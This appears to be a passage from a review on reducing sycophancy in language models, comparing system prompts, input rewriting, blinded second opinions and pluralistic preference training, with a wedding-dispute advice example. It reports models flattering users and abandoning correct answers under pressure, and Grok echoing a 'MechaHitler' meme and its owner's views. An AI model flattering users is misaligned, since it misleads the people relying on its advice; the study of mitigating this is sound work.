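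xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That may be right about the trigger, but it does not clear the training. A model with firmer training might have refused to join in under the same three lines, and xAI published neither its ablation results nor a test on another model. PolitiFact attributed Grok's repeated failures to both its training material and its instructions.

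### The case for system prompts

OpenAI could change GPT-4o's prompt in one night, while restoring an existing model took a day and retraining would have taken longer. People can also read a prompt, so Willison could compare two versions line by line, and xAI could find three suspect sentences among its instructions. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights in this way. However, someone who can read a prompt may still mispredict its effect, as OpenAI's first guess about the cause shows.

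A system prompt can also supply information that changing the user's message would not. For example, it can specify that a service is for tenants in Scotland, that it doesn't draft court documents, and that replies should be short unless the user asks for more. Claims that prompts can do this are the least disputed in the review.

Many operators can control a model only through its prompt. A small business that sets up a chatbot through a web form can't edit activations or retrain the model. An operator with programming access can also add steps in which other models rewrite text or give a second opinion, but those models need instructions too.

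Because system prompts are easy to change, developers can fall into the habit of responding to every problem by first adding a new line. Neumann and colleagues recommend that developers test prompts against clear thresholds before release, document each change, and check how it interacts with instructions from the model's provider, which the operator may not be able to see.

### Limits of changing the input

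Controlling the input works only if someone knows which feature of it causes the problem, and that feature differs between models. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) put four kinds of pressure on three models in six languages, using questions with known answers. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer on questions about common misconceptions.

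| Pressure from the user | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT 5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the answer is wrong | 56% | 31% | 39% |
| Reports that most people disagree | 41% | 47% | 17% |
| Doubts the answer | 39% | 25% | 13% |
| Makes an emotional appeal | 60% | 41% | 16% |

A filter that removed emotional appeals would target Llama's greatest weakness but not GPT's. A change can also backfire. Presenting the question as coming from a third party reduced sycophancy in Qwen but increased it in Llama.

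Rewriting can lose what the user meant. Suppose a woman writes that she has decided to leave her husband and asks how to tell the children. A rewriter that turns every statement into a question might produce "Should I leave my husband?", which reopens her decision and drops her question about the children. A rewriter that strips out emotion could remove the only sign that a user is in danger.

Extra calls also take time and money. If a message has 200 tokens and the reply 400, rewriting the message first raises the number of generated tokens from 400 to about 600, and the user waits for both steps. A smaller model could do the rewriting more cheaply, but it may make more mistakes.

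An agent that searches the web or reads files creates a harder problem, because most of its input doesn't come from the user. Willison (2025) quotes xAI on two such faults in Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet because it had none, and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought about a topic, it looked up the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Rewording the user's question would not have cleaned up the search results, and a filter would have had to recognise the meme as unreliable. xAI instead told the model to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity. A general instruction like this may be the only practical option for an open-ended agent, though xAI did not report how well it worked.

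### Rewriting users' words without telling them

Services already add text that users never see, including system prompts and summaries of past conversations. Replacing a user's own words goes further, because the user gets an answer to something they did not write and can't spot a mistake in the rewriting. If the woman in the example received a list of reasons to stay married, she would probably conclude that the service disapproved of her decision.

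The choice of question can change the answer, as Parikh found. Few people object when search engines correct their spelling, but those corrections usually leave the question the same. An operator such as a shop could exploit rewriting by turning "Your refund policy is illegal" into "How does the refund policy work?", and the customer would have no way to tell this apart from a rewrite meant to reduce flattery.

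Disclosing the rewrite removes most of the objection. The service can show the user the question it answered and offer to reply to the original message instead. Showing the question preserves the benefit of the rewrite because the original assertion stays out of the answering model's context. Later turns are harder to handle. If the stored conversation contains the user's original messages, the assertion returns with the next question, but if it contains the rewrites, the model may not understand a user who refers back to their own words.

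Rewriting a user's message is easier to defend when the rewritten version goes only to a second model that gives an opinion, because the main model still answers the original. Operators should disclose this kind of rewriting too, but a mistake in it is less likely to change what the reply is about.

### An advice service that must not flatter

Suppose an operator runs a personal advice service, and a user writes: "I didn't invite my sister to my wedding because she makes everything about herself. My parents are furious, but I know I was right. How do I get them to drop it?" A flattering reply would endorse the decision and suggest arguments to use on the parents. The operator has five main options.

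| Option | What it changes | Cost | Likely failure | Specific test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The rule for every reply | A few dozen tokens | Too weak, or turns the model against users who are right | Conflicts in which the user did nothing wrong |
| Rewriting step | The wording the model answers | One call before each reply | Loses a request, a fact or a sign of distress | People compare messages with their rewrites |
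| Blinded second opinion | Adds a verdict from a copy that doesn't know who is asking | One or two calls per dispute | The user's one-sided story remains | The same conflict as told by each party |
| Late specific reminder | The end of a long context | A monitoring call every few turns | Wears off, or repeats the monitor's errors | Long conversations, with an unrelated reminder as a control |
| Further training | The model's weights | Data, computation and access to the weights | Excessive criticism and odd side effects | Kinds of conflict absent from the training data |

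An instruction is the natural starting point because it takes almost no effort to add. "Do not flatter the user" gives the model little guidance, and a similar instruction made GPT-4.1 side against users in the experiments on blinding. Pokharel and Agrawal found that instructions to reason through the question reduced sycophancy more than instructions to put accuracy before agreement. Their questions were factual, but the same approach could help here. The prompt could tell the model to work out, before it replies, how the sister and the parents would describe the events.

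A good rewrite would keep the facts and both parts of the problem: "Someone did not invite their sister to their wedding, because they feel she draws attention to herself. Their parents are angry. Was this reasonable, and how could the person talk to the parents?" This version removes the phrase "I know I was right" but keeps the request for help. "Should I have invited my sister?" would be a bad rewrite because it leaves out the sister's behavior, the parents' anger and the request for help talking to them.

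A fresh copy of the model could give a second opinion on the story, with letters in place of "I" and "my sister". In the self-calling experiment this greatly reduced favouritism, but those prompts contained both sides' full accounts. Here the user wrote the whole story, and changing the labels does not add the sister's version. The copy would need an instruction to list what it doesn't know, such as whether the sister has ever disrupted a family event.

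Late reminders matter only in long conversations. If the user keeps complaining about the sister, a monitor could add a note that the last three replies accepted the user's description of her without question. In the persona experiments, notes written for a particular lapse worked better than general ones, but the operator would pay for the monitoring even in conversations that never go wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, offer a training method for this kind of service:

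1. For each conflict, the model lists the people whom the advice could affect and keeps the most relevant, for example three.
2. It writes ten candidate replies. Some answer the original message, some take another person's perspective, and some respond to a version rewritten from another point of view.
3. A frozen copy of the model plays each affected person, and the user, and accepts or vetoes each reply.
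4. Training makes replies that everyone accepts more probable than replies that anyone vetoes.

Rewriting thus helps produce the training data and isn't needed once the service is running. Across four models, the method reduced the average gap between how often the models and people endorsed users on general advice questions from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Endorsement of users who said they intended to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. As a side effect, some trained models replied as though they were one of the people in the story and described their own hurt feelings, but a further round of training fixed this. The researchers trained a separate model for each type of test, so the results don't show how well the training carries over to new types of question.

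Their measures are useful for any of the five options. One uses pairs of posts in which opposing parties describe the same conflict. A service that tells both narrators they did nothing wrong is flattering at least one of them, and training reduced how often this happened from 62.9% to 26.6%. The researchers also count how often a model blames both narrators, which catches excessive criticism. On general advice, the target is for the model to endorse users as often as people do, rather than never. This measure leaves out neutral replies, so an operator should also check whether the service has become evasive.

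The operator can also vary the social cues around each situation, such as confidence, hedging and a claim that others agree, as Huang and colleagues did. The model's judgement of the wedding dispute should stay about the same whether the user is confident or unsure. Separate raters should check that each reply still helps the user with the parents.

To detect a fall in double approval from 60% to 50% with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 390 pairs for each version of the service, or probably fewer if both versions answer the same pairs. It makes sense to test the instruction first, then add a second opinion only for messages that describe a dispute, so that users with other requests don't pay or wait for it. If the operator controls the weights and handles many disputes, training may be cheaper in the long run. The operator should repeat the tests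 whenever the provider updates the model, since an update can bring flattery back even if the prompt hasn't changed.
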